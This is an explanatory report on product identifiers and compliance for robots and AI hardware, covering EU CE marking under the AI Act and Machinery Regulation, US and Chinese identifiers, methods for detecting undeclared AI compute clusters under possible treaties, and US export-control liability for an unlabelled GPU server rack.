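Providers also have a grace period for systems already on the market. The duties generally apply to these systems only if the provider significantly changes their design after the new date. According to Cuatrecasas, the amending law clarifies that the test concerns the first unit of a type. Later units of an unchanged design can therefore also be exempt, so the date of a model's first sale is worth documenting.

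More important for robot makers, the amending law also moves the Machinery Regulation to a different part of the Act's list of product laws. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* cites the lawmakers' explanation that applying the Act and the Regulation together might lead to overlaps. Only a few of the Act's articles still apply to high-risk AI in products under that part of the list, chiefly the rule that classifies a system as high-risk and some closing provisions.

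So when a robot's AI counts as high-risk only because it keeps the robot from hurting people, the Act's rules on CE marks, importers and distributors no longer apply to it. The robot still needs a CE mark under the Machinery Regulation. This spares makers two sets of paperwork for the same safety function. Requirements specific to AI, such as keeping logs of what a system does, will apply to these robots only if machinery law includes them.

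A robot that also has one of the listed uses remains under the Act. For example, a system that infers people's emotions from the robot's camera is high-risk because of that use, whatever machine it is in.

### What a CE mark on an accelerator card means

A CE mark on a typical AI accelerator card refers to the rules on electromagnetic interference and on hazardous substances such as lead, not to laws specific to AI. A complete server that plugs into the mains must also meet electrical safety rules. From December 2027, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act is due to add cybersecurity requirements for most products with digital elements.

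None of these assessments covers what the card will compute. The same CE-marked card can run recruitment software that the AI Act classifies as high-risk or a weather simulation that the Act does not regulate. The provider of the recruitment software has to mark and register that system, and the card's CE mark does not meet that duty.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10²⁵ operations to train it. The developer must then notify the European Commission about the model, but the notification rule does not require the chips used for training to be marked or registered.

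A missing CE mark on a card is weak evidence of wrongdoing, because the card may have come from a dealer outside the EU or been sold only to server manufacturers, who mark the finished machine. The presence of a mark is also weak evidence of compliance, since anyone who can print a false serial-number sticker can also print a CE mark.

### When a mark, declaration or registration is missing

EU law treats a missing mark or document as a fault in itself, called formal non-compliance, even if the product is safe. The authority orders the responsible company to correct the fault. If the company does not, the authority must restrict or ban sales, or have the product withdrawn from dealers or recalled from users. The laws differ in which faults they list:

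| Fault | Common framework | Machinery Regulation | AI Act, high-risk systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| No CE mark | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No declaration of conformity | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No technical documentation | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No maker's or importer's address | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| No type, year or existing serial number | Not listed | Yes | Not listed |
| Not in the EU database | No database | No database | Yes, where registration is compulsory |

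The Machinery Regulation is the strictest on identification because it also lets authorities act when a maker or importer fails to meet "any other administrative requirement", such as when a maker assigns numbers to its robots but does not mark the robots with them. The European Union has applied the regulation's enforcement chapter to machines under the old directive since July 2023, so authorities need not wait until January to use it.

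If an authority suspects that a machine is dangerous, it follows a different procedure. It evaluates the machine against all the safety requirements and can order corrections within a period that reflects the seriousness of the risk. If the company does not comply, the authority must have the machine withdrawn, recalled or kept off the market, and it informs the European Commission and the other member states. If none of them objects within three months, the measure counts as justified and the other countries must take similar steps. A paperwork fault can lead to this procedure, because a maker that never wrote the documentation may never have analysed the risks.

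Each member state sets its own penalties under the Machinery Regulation. Providers, importers and distributors of high-risk systems that breach the AI Act can face fines of up to €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

### Radio and drone identifiers in the United States

The United States has no single equivalent of the CE mark. The most common federal identifier on a robot is the FCC ID, which the Federal Communications Commission requires for most devices that transmit radio signals, including Wi-Fi and Bluetooth. An approved certification body reviews the test results before the device goes on sale. The ID combines a company code with a product code that the company chooses, so every unit of a model has the same ID.

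An FCC ID can help identify a robot that has lost its other labels. Anyone can look it up in a public database, which often includes test reports and photographs of the inside of the device. But many robot makers buy a pre-approved Wi-Fi module, and the robot may then show only the module's ID. Searching for that ID leads to the module's manufacturer, which may have sold the same part to hundreds of companies.

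Accelerator cards do not usually transmit radio signals on purpose, so they have no FCC ID, and their suppliers only have to declare that the cards stay within interference limits. If a robot with Wi-Fi has no visible FCC ID, this suggests that nobody approved it for the American market or that the ID is elsewhere, such as on its screen.

The Federal Aviation Administration's Remote ID rule requires most drones that need registration to broadcast an individual identifier, usually a serial number, during flight. They must also broadcast their position, altitude and speed, and the location of their controls or take-off point. Operators have had to follow the rule since September 2023. People nearby can pick up the signal on a suitable phone, but only the authorities can match the serial number to the registered owner.

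Remote ID comes closest to what some lawmakers want for AI chips, but drones are easier to monitor. A police officer who sees a drone but receives no signal has reason to suspect a violation, although the drone may be exempt because it is very light or in an approved flying area. A chip inside a data centre is out of sight, so nobody would notice a missing signal in this way. A drone calculates its own position and could report a false one, but its signal has a short range, so anyone who receives it knows that the transmitter is nearby.

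### China's compulsory certification and robot codes

China requires certification for products in an official catalogue, which includes many household appliances and much computer equipment. Companies may not sell or import these products, or use them in business, without the China Compulsory Certification (CCC) mark. For most of them, an approved body tests samples and inspects the factory before issuing a certificate, then makes follow-up checks. This is stricter than the European system, in which many makers assess their own products, although China now allows self-declaration for some categories. The certificate covers a product model and does not address AI use. Robots have largely relied on a separate, voluntary certification.

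In May 2026 a standards committee under China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology released a specification that gives each humanoid robot its own identity code. Xinhua's *China rolls out "digital ID" system to regulate booming humanoid robot sector* (2026), from the state news agency, sets out the code's 29 digits:

| Part of the code | Digits |
|---|---|
| Country | 2 |
| Company | 4 |
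| Product model | 6 |
| Serial number | 17 |

The European rules have no equivalent of China's 17-digit serial number. An EU type number may be the same on every unit, whereas the Chinese code is supposed to be unique to one robot. *‘ID cards’ for humanoid robots to strengthen domestic industry* (2026), in the state-run newspaper Global Times, adds that the code must be unalterable and last from the factory until the robot is scrapped.

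The system also covers repairs, which often make other records inaccurate. Zhou (2026), in *人形机器人拥有“身份证” 行业探索全生命周期管理*, a Chinese-language article on Xinhua's website, reports that a repairer who replaces a key part needs authorisation and must relink the robot's code and retest the robot. Anyone recycling a robot must first erase its stored data and remove every link to the code. Zhou also reports that the standard bans refurbishing and reselling scrapped robots. If companies follow these rules, the register will be more accurate than a list that records only the first sale.

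It is unclear how binding the system is. Xinhua describes a strict "no code, no market access" rule, and Zhou writes that makers must file every humanoid robot sold or used in China. But the rule comes from a standard, and neither Xinhua nor the Global Times mentions a penalty for ignoring it. Zhou also treats large-scale implementation as unfinished. By early June, more than 100 companies had given codes to over 28,000 robots. Xinhua counts more than 500 key companies in the industry, so many had probably not joined.

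The published descriptions also do not specify whether a robot's code is only a number on a plate or is backed by a secret key. Yu Xiuming of the China Electronics Standardization Institute told Xinhua he hopes other countries will recognise the codes, but their authorities would need to know which kind they were accepting.

| Identifier | What it identifies | Who checks before sale |
|---|---|---|
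| CE mark with type number | A model | Usually the maker; sometimes a notified body |
| FCC ID | A model of radio device | An approved certification body |
| Remote ID | An individual drone | The maker, which declares compliance to the aviation authority |
| CCC mark | A model | Usually an approved certification body |
| Chinese humanoid code | An individual robot | The maker registers the robot; any outside check is unclear |

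### A service robot with no serial number and no CE mark

Suppose that in March 2027 a dealer in Lyon offers hotels a cleaning robot from a manufacturer outside the EU. An importer in Rotterdam has brought in 400 of them. The robot has a plate with a model name, but no serial number or CE mark.

The dealer should have checked for the CE mark before offering the robot for sale. It must immediately stop selling the robot until the fault is corrected, and make sure that any it has already sold are corrected too. It should ask the importer for the declaration of conformity. If the robot presents a risk, the dealer must also inform the authorities and either the importer or the manufacturer.

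The importer should not have put the robot on the market, and its next step depends on what the manufacturer has done. If the manufacturer assessed the robot properly but forgot the CE mark, it can supply the declaration and have the mark added. If it never did the assessment, adding the mark would be false, so the manufacturer must first test the robot and write the documentation. The importer can't fix this by adding its own CE mark unless it sells the robot under its own brand and takes on all the manufacturer's duties.

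The missing serial number may not be a fault, because the robots must carry serial numbers only if the manufacturer assigns them. The authority would ask the manufacturer whether it does. If it doesn't, the plate needs only the model and year, with the contact details of the manufacturer and importer.

The French authority can order the importer or dealer to end the formal non-compliance. If they don't, it must restrict or ban sales, or have the robots withdrawn or recalled. If it finds a danger, such as a robot that fails to stop for people, it can also order safety corrections. In serious cases, the EU's 2019 regulation on market surveillance also allows authorities to have dangerous products destroyed or made inoperable.

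Serial numbers would make a recall much cheaper. If 60 of the 400 robots have a faulty battery and the manufacturer knows their serial numbers, the importer can recall only those 60. Without serial numbers on the machines, it may have to recall all 400. It would also need dealers' sales records to find the hotels, because the regulation's tracing duty does not cover final customers.

Almost none of the AI Act applies to the robot's obstacle detection, because the 2026 amendment left that function to machinery law. If the robot also inferred guests' emotions from their faces, the provider of the emotion-recognition system would normally have to register it and give it a CE mark under the Act from 2 December 2027. But this robot went on sale in March, so the grace period could exempt it as long as its design did not change significantly.

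The case would be harder if a hotel bought the robot from a foreign website without an importer. The 2019 regulation addresses this by requiring a company or representative in the EU to be responsible for such products, and its name must be on the product, its packaging or its documents. If customs officers find that this name or the CE mark is missing, they can hold the robot at the border. They must release it if the market surveillance authority does not ask them within four working days to keep holding it, provided the robot meets the other conditions for entry.

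## How could undeclared AI hardware be found?

Label checks, certificates and location queries all begin with a device or an owner that officials already know about. When an owner deliberately doesn't report hardware, officials have to begin with purchases, electricity use, the building and the people who work in it, which the owner can't easily keep private. No international rule yet requires anyone to declare AI chips, so most research on the subject asks how governments could enforce a future agreement to limit AI training. Investigators looking for smuggled servers have much the same problem.

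*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect violations. Countries could use five without the suspected country's permission: remote sensing, informants, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) treats finding hidden data centres as a separate goal from checking declared ones, and rates satellite images as only a supplement to stronger evidence, much of which comes from people.

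### Production and purchase records

The number of chips unaccounted for gives a rough ceiling on how many could be hidden. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) estimates this number from public figures. Of about 20.2 million H100-equivalents in the world, Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Of the other 4.5 million, 1.12 million belong to owners in China and 3.36 million to smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million untraced.

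The estimate is uncertain, since Epoch AI corrected an error just as large in April 2026. It also doesn't show whether the chips are in one place.

Customs data can narrow the search to a region. Wasil and colleagues suggest looking for places that import far more GPUs than their declared data centres need. This works best for thousands of chips at a time, and trading hubs would cause many false alarms because chips pass through them on the way elsewhere. It misses chips made inside the country and those imported before monitoring began.

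Payment records could also help reveal undeclared hardware. At the 2025 price of roughly $31,000 each, 10,000 H100 chips cost over $300 million. Governments could require banks to report purchases that large, much as American banks already report suspicious transactions. One such report in the early 2010s led to arrests in an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than $100 million. A buyer who splits the order among shell companies is harder to detect.

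Buyers' public documents sometimes contain evidence of undeclared AI hardware. Tom's Hardware's *China plans 39 AI data centers with 115,000 restricted Nvidia Hopper GPUs* reports that Bloomberg found the plans in investment documents, tenders and filings. One site in Xinjiang accounted for 80,500 of the planned GPUs. But a tender shows only what someone hoped to buy, so an analyst who counted planned chips as delivered could report a large illegal cluster that does not exist.

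A computer can be missing from public lists without anyone having concealed it. The Top500 ranking of supercomputers, for example, covers only machines whose owners submit a test result. In April 2026, China's industry ministry publicly announced 1,882 exaflops of domestic computing power, over 6,000 times what the Top500 shows for the country. The Star's *China's dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026) reports some experts' view that this gap points to a "dark pool", but acknowledges that the two figures aren't directly comparable.

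### The electricity that 10,000 chips use

A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10.2 kW, so 10,000 of the chips need 1,250 servers and

1,250 × 10.2 kW ≈ 13 MW

Cooling and electrical losses might add 30 per cent, for a total of about 17 MW. Published figures are lower. Koopmanschap and Barten use 10 MW for 10,000 H100s. In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) put a cluster of 100,000 at about 150 MW, or 15 MW per 10,000.

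At 17 MW, the hidden site would use about as much electricity as 150 average American industrial customers. American industry uses roughly 1,000 terawatt-hours a year across about a million customers, or a little over 0.1 MW each. The site would still be tiny beside the largest AI data centres, using less than 2 per cent of the power of a one-gigawatt site.

A utility would certainly notice a new 17 MW customer, but it might not know what the customer was doing, because servers that run day and night produce a flat load, as do paper mills, chemical plants, smelters and cryptocurrency mines. US officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 ordinary data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably too low because it leaves out many Chinese and private company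 sites.

Foreign governments would have to get the utility's cooperation or steal its records. An owner with private generators might not appear in those records. Koopmanschap and Barten expect private generation to become more normal for data centres, which would make it less suspicious.

### Cooling equipment seen from above

Nearly all the electricity that servers use turns into heat, and the equipment that removes the heat usually stands outside. Analysts at Epoch AI look for it in satellite images, along with backup generators and substations. Koopmanschap and Barten describe how these signs fade as a site gets smaller:

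| H100-equivalents | Continuous power | Visible cooling | What it resembles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants | Few buildings of its size |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Hospitals, hotels, supermarkets |
| 100 | About 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | A large share of commercial buildings |

A site with 10,000 H100s needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3 per cent of smaller ones do. A row of cooling towers beside a small building is therefore unusual enough to justify a closer look.

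The limit of 10,000 is based on one piece of open research. Joshua Clymer wrote a program that identifies data centres from images. It recognised every site above 10 MW in his sample but missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which was 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that intelligence agencies may do better. Their estimate also assumes that the owner does not try to hide the site.

Even a good program produces mostly false alarms when hidden sites are rare. Suppose a country has 10,000 buildings with industrial cooling, and one of them hides a data centre. A program that catches every data centre but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the other buildings would list 101. If electricity records then cleared 95 per cent of the 100 false alarms, about six buildings would remain, few enough to visit. The electricity check would probably clear fewer, because a chemical plant with cooling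 towers is also likely to have a flat electricity load, like a data centre.

Infrared cameras can show whether a site is running. *From Land Clearing to Thermal Signatures*, by SynMax, which sells this kind of monitoring, describes a drone flight over a 50 MW data hall in Vineland, New Jersey. The hall had a reported start date of October 2025 and its rooftop cooling was in place, but the cooling units were uniformly cold, so it wasn't yet operating. Drones need permission to fly over a site, which a government hiding AI hardware would refuse. Satellites don't need permission, but Landsat-8's thermal images have a resolution of only 100 metres. The newer commercial satellite HotSat-2 reaches 3.5 metres. Bakeries and foundries can also have warm roofs, so heat is more useful for checking a suspected site than for finding one.

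### Building sites and the sea floor

Observers have more time to spot a data center while it is being built. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that the large projects Epoch AI follows take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to go from construction to operation. Low-resolution satellite images can show cleared land and new buildings, and analysts can check old images once they suspect a site. But someone who puts 1,250 servers in an existing warehouse clears no land, and might add only a power connection and some cooling equipment, which a cold store would also need.

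Teague and colleagues found that a cluster of 100,000 H100s on the seabed could stay hidden once it was running. The water would disperse its heat in most coastal conditions, radar can't detect submerged objects, and a listening device would have to be within roughly 5 to 20 km to pick it up. Even then, the hum of the cluster's electrical transformers would sound much like that of a wind farm or a pumping station.

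Building an underwater AI cluster would be hard to conceal. Only about 60 ships in the world lay submarine cables, and perhaps 20 to 30 of those could lay the power cable it would need. Observers can track these ships and watch the few shipyards able to make the pressure hulls. Repairs would also be difficult. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. Teague and colleagues conclude that a government hiding a cluster would more likely use an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the machines.

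### Informants and intelligence agencies

The chance of finding a hidden data centre depends more on how many people know about it than on how much land it covers. Builders, electricians, technicians, guards and suppliers all see part of it. If 50 people know and each has an independent 2 per cent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance of at least one report that year is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or 64 per cent. With 200 people it is 98 per cent. These figures are invented for illustration, and each person's chance of reporting could be close to zero in a country that punishes informants.

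Baker and colleagues reach a similar judgement without a calculation. They consider whistleblower programmes simple and ready to use, but think their effectiveness depends on the number of accomplices and their loyalty. Large rewards have worked in finance. Three informants shared $83 million for exposing the misuse of customers' funds at the investment bank Merrill Lynch, which paid $415 million in 2016 to settle the case. Since a determined government could stop its employees from contacting inspectors, Wasil and colleagues suggest that inspectors regularly interview staff in person. However, inspectors would need a list of staff, which only declared organisations would supply.

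Tips about undeclared AI hardware can be honest but mistaken. For example, a neighbour could take a cryptocurrency mine for an AI cluster, because both have the same fan noise and lorry traffic.

Intercepted communications are of limited use because the heavy traffic of a training run stays on the cables between the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten describe the traffic that leaves the building as modest and intermittent. Sensors that pick up vibration, sound or electromagnetic emissions have to be near the site, so agencies can use them to confirm a suspicion, particularly about an underground site, but not to search a country.

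Remote monitoring has worked for some arms control treaties, but it would be less effective at finding small amounts of AI hardware. The first few nuclear treaties between the United States and the Soviet Union relied entirely on satellites, radar and other monitoring tools that each country operated itself, according to *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023). A missile test shows up on radar and a nuclear explosion shakes the ground, but a few racks of servers have no comparable signal.

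### Newer chips and smaller sites

Newer chips need less electricity for the same work. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimates that a Google data centre in Nebraska has 199,000 H100-equivalents and that its computing equipment draws 237 MW, or 1.2 kW per H100-equivalent. It projects 904,000 H100-equivalents and 395 MW by the third quarter of 2028, or 0.44 kW each. At that rate, 10,000 H100-equivalents would need only 4.4 MW for the computing equipment, which is below the size at which Clymer's program worked. They would also fit in about 16 of Nvidia's Vera Rubin racks, by the draft treaty's measure.

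Smugglers today are more likely to have older chips, so improvements in chips' energy efficiency will reach hidden sites later than declared ones. Even so, a detection limit set in megawatts will allow more hidden computing power every year.

Dividing the hardware among more sites weakens the signal further. Ten sites of 1,000 H100s would each draw about 1.7 MW, and a hundred sites of 100 about 170 kW. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that millions of American commercial customers have loads like the latter. Smaller sites are also hard to find in public sources. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that many sites below 100 MW "could add up to significant levels of AI compute". The sites in Epoch AI's database of large data centres hold only 15 per cent of the world's AI chips.

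*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* recommends tracking chips from the factory instead of hunting for data centres, partly because developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, and partly because about 500 existing data centres have more than 10 MW of capacity, enough room for many small clusters among ordinary servers.

*Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that a combination of methods makes it "highly unlikely" that anyone could keep such an operation secret. Splitting a training run over a hundred sites weakens the physical signal, but it requires more landlords, technicians and network connections than a run at one site, so somebody is more likely to talk. A 2023 essay in Asterisk similarly predicted that standard intelligence work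 could probably find decentralised training. Nobody has tested either claim against a real attempt at concealment, and MIRI has an interest in the answer because its draft treaty depends on it.

### How large a hidden cluster could be

The available estimates measure different things:

- about 1 million H100-equivalents, Koopmanschap and Barten's rough ceiling on chips with no known owner;
- 660,000, Epoch AI's median estimate of the computing power smuggled into China through 2025, about 3 per cent of the world's stock and roughly what the AI company xAI had at the time;
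- about 300,000, if the AI Futures Project is right that officials could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit, calls for delaying the development of superintelligence until 2040, according to Axios' *First look* (2026). Its proposal, Plan A, is a verified agreement between the United States and China. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that the figure of 98.5 per cent assumes that most chips are in enormous data centres and that investigators could trace the rest through the customer records of Nvidia, TSMC and others. The figure therefore also assumes that both governments cooperate and that the records name the real customers, though the smuggling cases give reason to doubt the records. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox similarly puts about 99 per cent of relevant computing power in large data centres that owners could declare.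 But according to *Additional research for Plan A*, members of the team had different intuitions about covert projects and remain substantially uncertain.

A single hidden cluster would almost certainly be smaller than any of these totals, because the missing chips belong to many owners and the Chinese government may know about some of the chips smuggled past American officials. Koopmanschap and Barten think it would be difficult to conceal 100,000 H100-equivalents in one place, but they can't rule out a cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 if the owner is actively hiding the site.

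Neither they nor Teague and colleagues estimate how many years such a site would last before someone found it. It might not need years. At the speed MIRI's drafters assumed when they set their limit of 16 H100s, larger clusters would reach the limits in several proposals in these times:

| Training run | 1,000 H100s | 10,000 H100s | 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ operations | 12 days | 28 hours | 3 hours |
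| 10²⁵ operations | 4 months | 12 days | 28 hours |
| 10²⁷ operations | 32 years | 3 years | 4 months |

These times are for chips running at full speed, and real runs commonly take two or three times as long. Even so, inspectors who took a year to find a site with 10,000 H100s would be far too late to prevent a run of 10²⁵ operations, though they would have a good chance of stopping one of 10²⁷.

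Waiting for the hardware to wear out would not help much either. If 5 per cent of the chips failed each year and the owner could not replace them, 77 per cent would still work after five years.

### What treaties would require owners to declare

MIRI's draft treaty has the strictest duty. Within the 120 days it allows for the first register, governments would also have to find every group of chips larger than 16 H100-equivalents and move it to a declared site. For transfers abroad, both countries would agree on the route and on who had custody of the chips on the way. Scher and colleagues cite two precedents. Under the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty, countries gave each other inventories of their large warships, and under the 1991 START I treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the coordinates of their strategic weapons. Small groups of chips would be harder to find than warships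 or missile silos, which are large and few, because 16 H100s fit in two servers.

Other proposals set higher thresholds. Koopmanschap and Barten compared eight proposals, only four of which specify numbers. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, would require licences starting at 10¹⁷ operations per second, or about 100 H100s. Anthony Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* starts at ten times that. Both would ban training runs above 10²⁷ operations. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* would ban them above 10²⁵, and MIRI's draft above 10²⁴.

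All three starting points are below the 10,000 H100-equivalents at which satellites become reliable, and the one in MIRI's draft is 625 times lower. Between the starting points and that level, governments would depend on sales records, informants and inspections at short notice. Inspections alone could not find everything. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 a year, which would cover at most about 5 per cent of the world's data centres above 10 MW. A treaty on chips would need many more inspections, or very good leads.

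Koopmanschap and Barten point out that if no new chips could reach hidden sites, governments would have to find the existing undeclared stock only once, when the agreement began. They think controls on new chips are feasible because so few factories can make advanced ones. They think finding chips already sold is the part of enforcement most likely to fail as the thresholds come down.

Plan A's supporters accept that some chips would stay hidden. According to Rodriguez and Cox, the supporters expect that a covert project using smuggled chips could not keep pace with the declared projects, which would continue under inspection. This argument applies less to MIRI's treaty, which would halt progress in declared projects. A slow hidden project could then overtake them, so the same 300,000 missing chips would be a greater threat to MIRI's treaty than to Plan A.

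## Who answers for a device that has no serial number or certificate?

EU law specifies which companies must correct the problem if a robot has no CE mark, but no comparable rule covers an AI server that has lost its labels. US export law doesn't require owners to keep serial-number stickers on their servers, so having an unlabelled server is not an offence in itself. An investigator has to find out how the server got there and what each person who handled it knew.

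Suppose that on 1 December 2026 an inspector in a data centre in Johor, Malaysia, finds a rack of nine servers with eight GPUs each. There are no stickers on the cases or the boards. The operator says it bought the servers from a dealer and started running them on 1 July, but it can't find the invoice.

### Tracing the rack to its first buyer

The inspector first has to stop the evidence from changing. Switching the servers off could erase logs, and leaving them online would let someone alter evidence remotely, so it is usually best to disconnect them from the network and leave the power on. The inspector then photographs and seals the rack, and copies the records that could most easily disappear, such as the delivery log, repair tickets and customer contracts. An American official would need Malaysian help to do this. When BIS agents checked Megaspeed in Singapore in June 2025, they worked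 with local law enforcement, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

The inspector next reads the GPUs' built-in identities, and in this example all 72 are genuine. Nvidia can look up where it sent them, but it often sells to server makers, so the inspector may have to ask the server maker to identify the buyer of the finished machines.

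Serial numbers can let a server maker trace equipment within days. On 27 November 2026 Bloomberg reported that a Gigabyte system with 72 of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs was in a Shanghai data centre. Three days later Gigabyte announced that it had traced the serial numbers to shipments it made to a Malaysian customer in late 2025, according to The Straits Times' *Taiwan’s Gigabyte traces AI servers reportedly found in China to Malaysian customer*. Gigabyte did not name the customer and said it did not know how the equipment had reached Shanghai.

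*Gigabyte Says Malaysian Customer Received NVIDIA Servers Found In China* explains that Bloomberg found the servers' serial numbers in Chinese financial documents. A serial number in a document shows only that the writer knew the number. To prove that a machine was in Shanghai, someone would still have to read the number on the machine there.

Investigators can't always rely on companies to cooperate voluntarily. Commerce officials asked Nvidia for its records of sales to Megaspeed in May 2025, and prosecutors have since sent Nvidia subpoenas. *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas*, in the Straits Times, reports that prosecutors regard Nvidia as a witness, not a target, and that it has complied. Gigabyte, which is Taiwanese, said on 30 November that neither American nor Taiwanese investigators had contacted it.

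In the Johor example, the server maker replies that it delivered all nine servers to a Malaysian company on 1 November 2025. The inspector has to account for the eight months before the operator switched them on. Each handover should have left records with both parties, such as a seller's invoice and a buyer's payment record, or a carrier's waybill and a warehouse receipt.

The GPUs' counters also provide evidence. Suppose they show that each GPU has had its driver loaded for 9,000 hours. The operator has had them running for at most 153 days, or 3,672 hours, so they must have run for at least 5,328 hours before that. That is 222 of the 242 days after the first delivery. Nine such servers draw up to about 92 kW, so whoever ran them then should have electricity bills for that period.

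### Repair, resale, theft or diversion

| Cause | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Repair | Warranty case, technician's ticket, list of replaced parts | Every label is missing but no part has changed |
| Resale | Matching invoices and payments | The dealer can't say who sold it the servers |
| Theft | Police report or insurance claim | The first buyer never reported a loss |
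| Diversion | False end user, misdescribed goods, payments from an undisclosed company | Records show the servers running at the declared site |

Repair cannot explain the change of owner in Johor. If the first buyer can produce an electricity bill for the missing months and an invoice to the dealer, the inspector has found an ordinary resale, and the missing stickers are odd but harmless. If the first buyer never had a data centre, diversion is much more likely.

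A resale can also be a diversion. Until 19 November 2026, selling a rack to a Malaysian-owned operator needed no US licence, but selling the same rack to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company did, even if the paperwork was identical.

### What General Prohibition Ten forbids

In the US, General Prohibition Ten extends liability beyond the original exporter. Under BIS's *Part 736*, nobody may sell, buy, finance, store, use, transport, service or dispose of an item covered by the export rules while knowing that a violation has occurred, or is about to occur, in connection with it. The rule also applies to people outside the United States, according to BIS's *Part 764*. Someone who buys a server knowing that it was smuggled in 2024 can therefore be liable, even if it has since been through three honest sales.

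No licence exception applies, but people can ask for permission. The statute behind the rule allows such dealings with "valid authorization" (vLex, *50 U.S.C. § 4819 Penalties*).

"Knowledge" has the same wide meaning here as in the licensing rules, and BIS can infer it from someone's conscious disregard or wilful avoidance of facts. A 2025 settlement with Cadence, an American maker of chip-design software, is an example. NYU's *From Peanuts to Elephant-Sized Penalties* (2025) describes how Cadence kept supplying a Chinese military university through a customer called CSCC after the US government had put the university on the Entity List. Many employees had evidence that CSCC was an alias for the university. Its address closely matched one on the university's campus, technical staff had installed hardware at the university's sites, and finance staff had noticed that CSCC had no internet presence.

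Nobody alleged that Cadence's only export-control officer knew these facts. BIS relied on the combined knowledge of Cadence's staff, and the company's settlements with BIS and the Justice Department totaled $140 million. CSCC had signed a letter promising that no prohibited user was involved, but the letter did not protect Cadence.

Cadence violated General Prohibition Ten by transferring CSCC's hardware, software and technology to another company when it stopped selling to CSCC. The Johor operator could make a similar mistake by selling the rack after the inspector's visit. The visit may not prove a violation, but an operator who ignores the inspector's findings will have a much harder time claiming not to have known.

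### The warning signs BIS lists

Sellers don't have to investigate every customer. BIS's general guidance allows them to rely on a customer's statements unless there is a "red flag", a circumstance that should raise suspicion. They must then make inquiries. Several of the 29 listed red flags could apply to a rack without labels:

- the listed final destination is a freight company;
- the packaging doesn't suit the stated shipping method or destination;
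- the item's licence history is uncertain, including when a customer asks for repairs or upgrades;
- someone has altered the item for a more advanced use that would normally need a licence.

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) adds 11 red flags for AI chips. They include an unknown installation address, a customer with little or no online presence, and a data centre that cannot confirm it has enough power, cooling and space.

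Neither list mentions a missing serial number or label. A repairer could still treat an unlabelled server as having an uncertain licence history, but BIS would make this duty clearer by adding missing labels to the list.

### Who is responsible for the Johor rack

| Party | When it could be liable | Likely defence |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaker or server maker | It sold or serviced the rack despite strong signs of diversion | The sale was lawful and it had no duty to follow the rack |
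| Distributor | It accepted a false end user despite red flags | The customer lied convincingly |
| Reseller | It hid the buyer, or sold to one that needed a licence | No licence was necessary |
| Data-centre operator | It kept using the rack after learning of a violation | It bought in good faith |
| Tenant | It knew it was using smuggled hardware | It never saw the machine |

Jensen Huang told lawmakers on 1 December that Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them to China. The legal test goes beyond belief to include awareness of a high probability of diversion. After a closed hearing that day, Representative Brian Mast, who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, accused Huang of "wilful blindness" towards national security concerns. Mast's accusation is a political judgement. A week earlier, the US attorney general had said he had no reason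 to call Nvidia anything but "a good corporate citizen".

A seller can be liable even if another company ships the goods. GW Thompson Law describes a case in which BIS accused Unisol, a seller of thermal cameras, of acting with knowledge of a violation, not of exporting without a licence. The rule against acting with such knowledge also covers financing, so lenders are at risk too. According to the law firm MassPoint, banks may not rely on a customer's assurances that they have reason to know are false.

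The tenant's position is the least clear. General Prohibition Ten covers anyone who "uses" an item, which could include a company running programs on a rented GPU. But a tenant normally can't see the machine or its purchase records, so it would be difficult to prove that the tenant knew of a violation. BIS can also put a foreign company that acts against US national security interests on the Entity List, even if the company has broken no rule, as the law firm Hughes Hubbard notes in *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*.

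In some cases nobody is clearly liable. Suppose the Johor rack's first buyer was a shell company that has since dissolved, the dealer had no red flags to investigate, and the operator bought in good faith. The shell company's owners may have committed a crime, but investigators can't find them. Nobody else in the chain had a duty to keep the label or record the GPUs' numbers, and BIS does not require people who learn of a violation to report it. Local law may fill part of the gap. California, for example, punishes people who knowingly buy, sell or possess goods with the serial number removed, and sets a separate penalty for computer chips.

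### When a government can take the equipment

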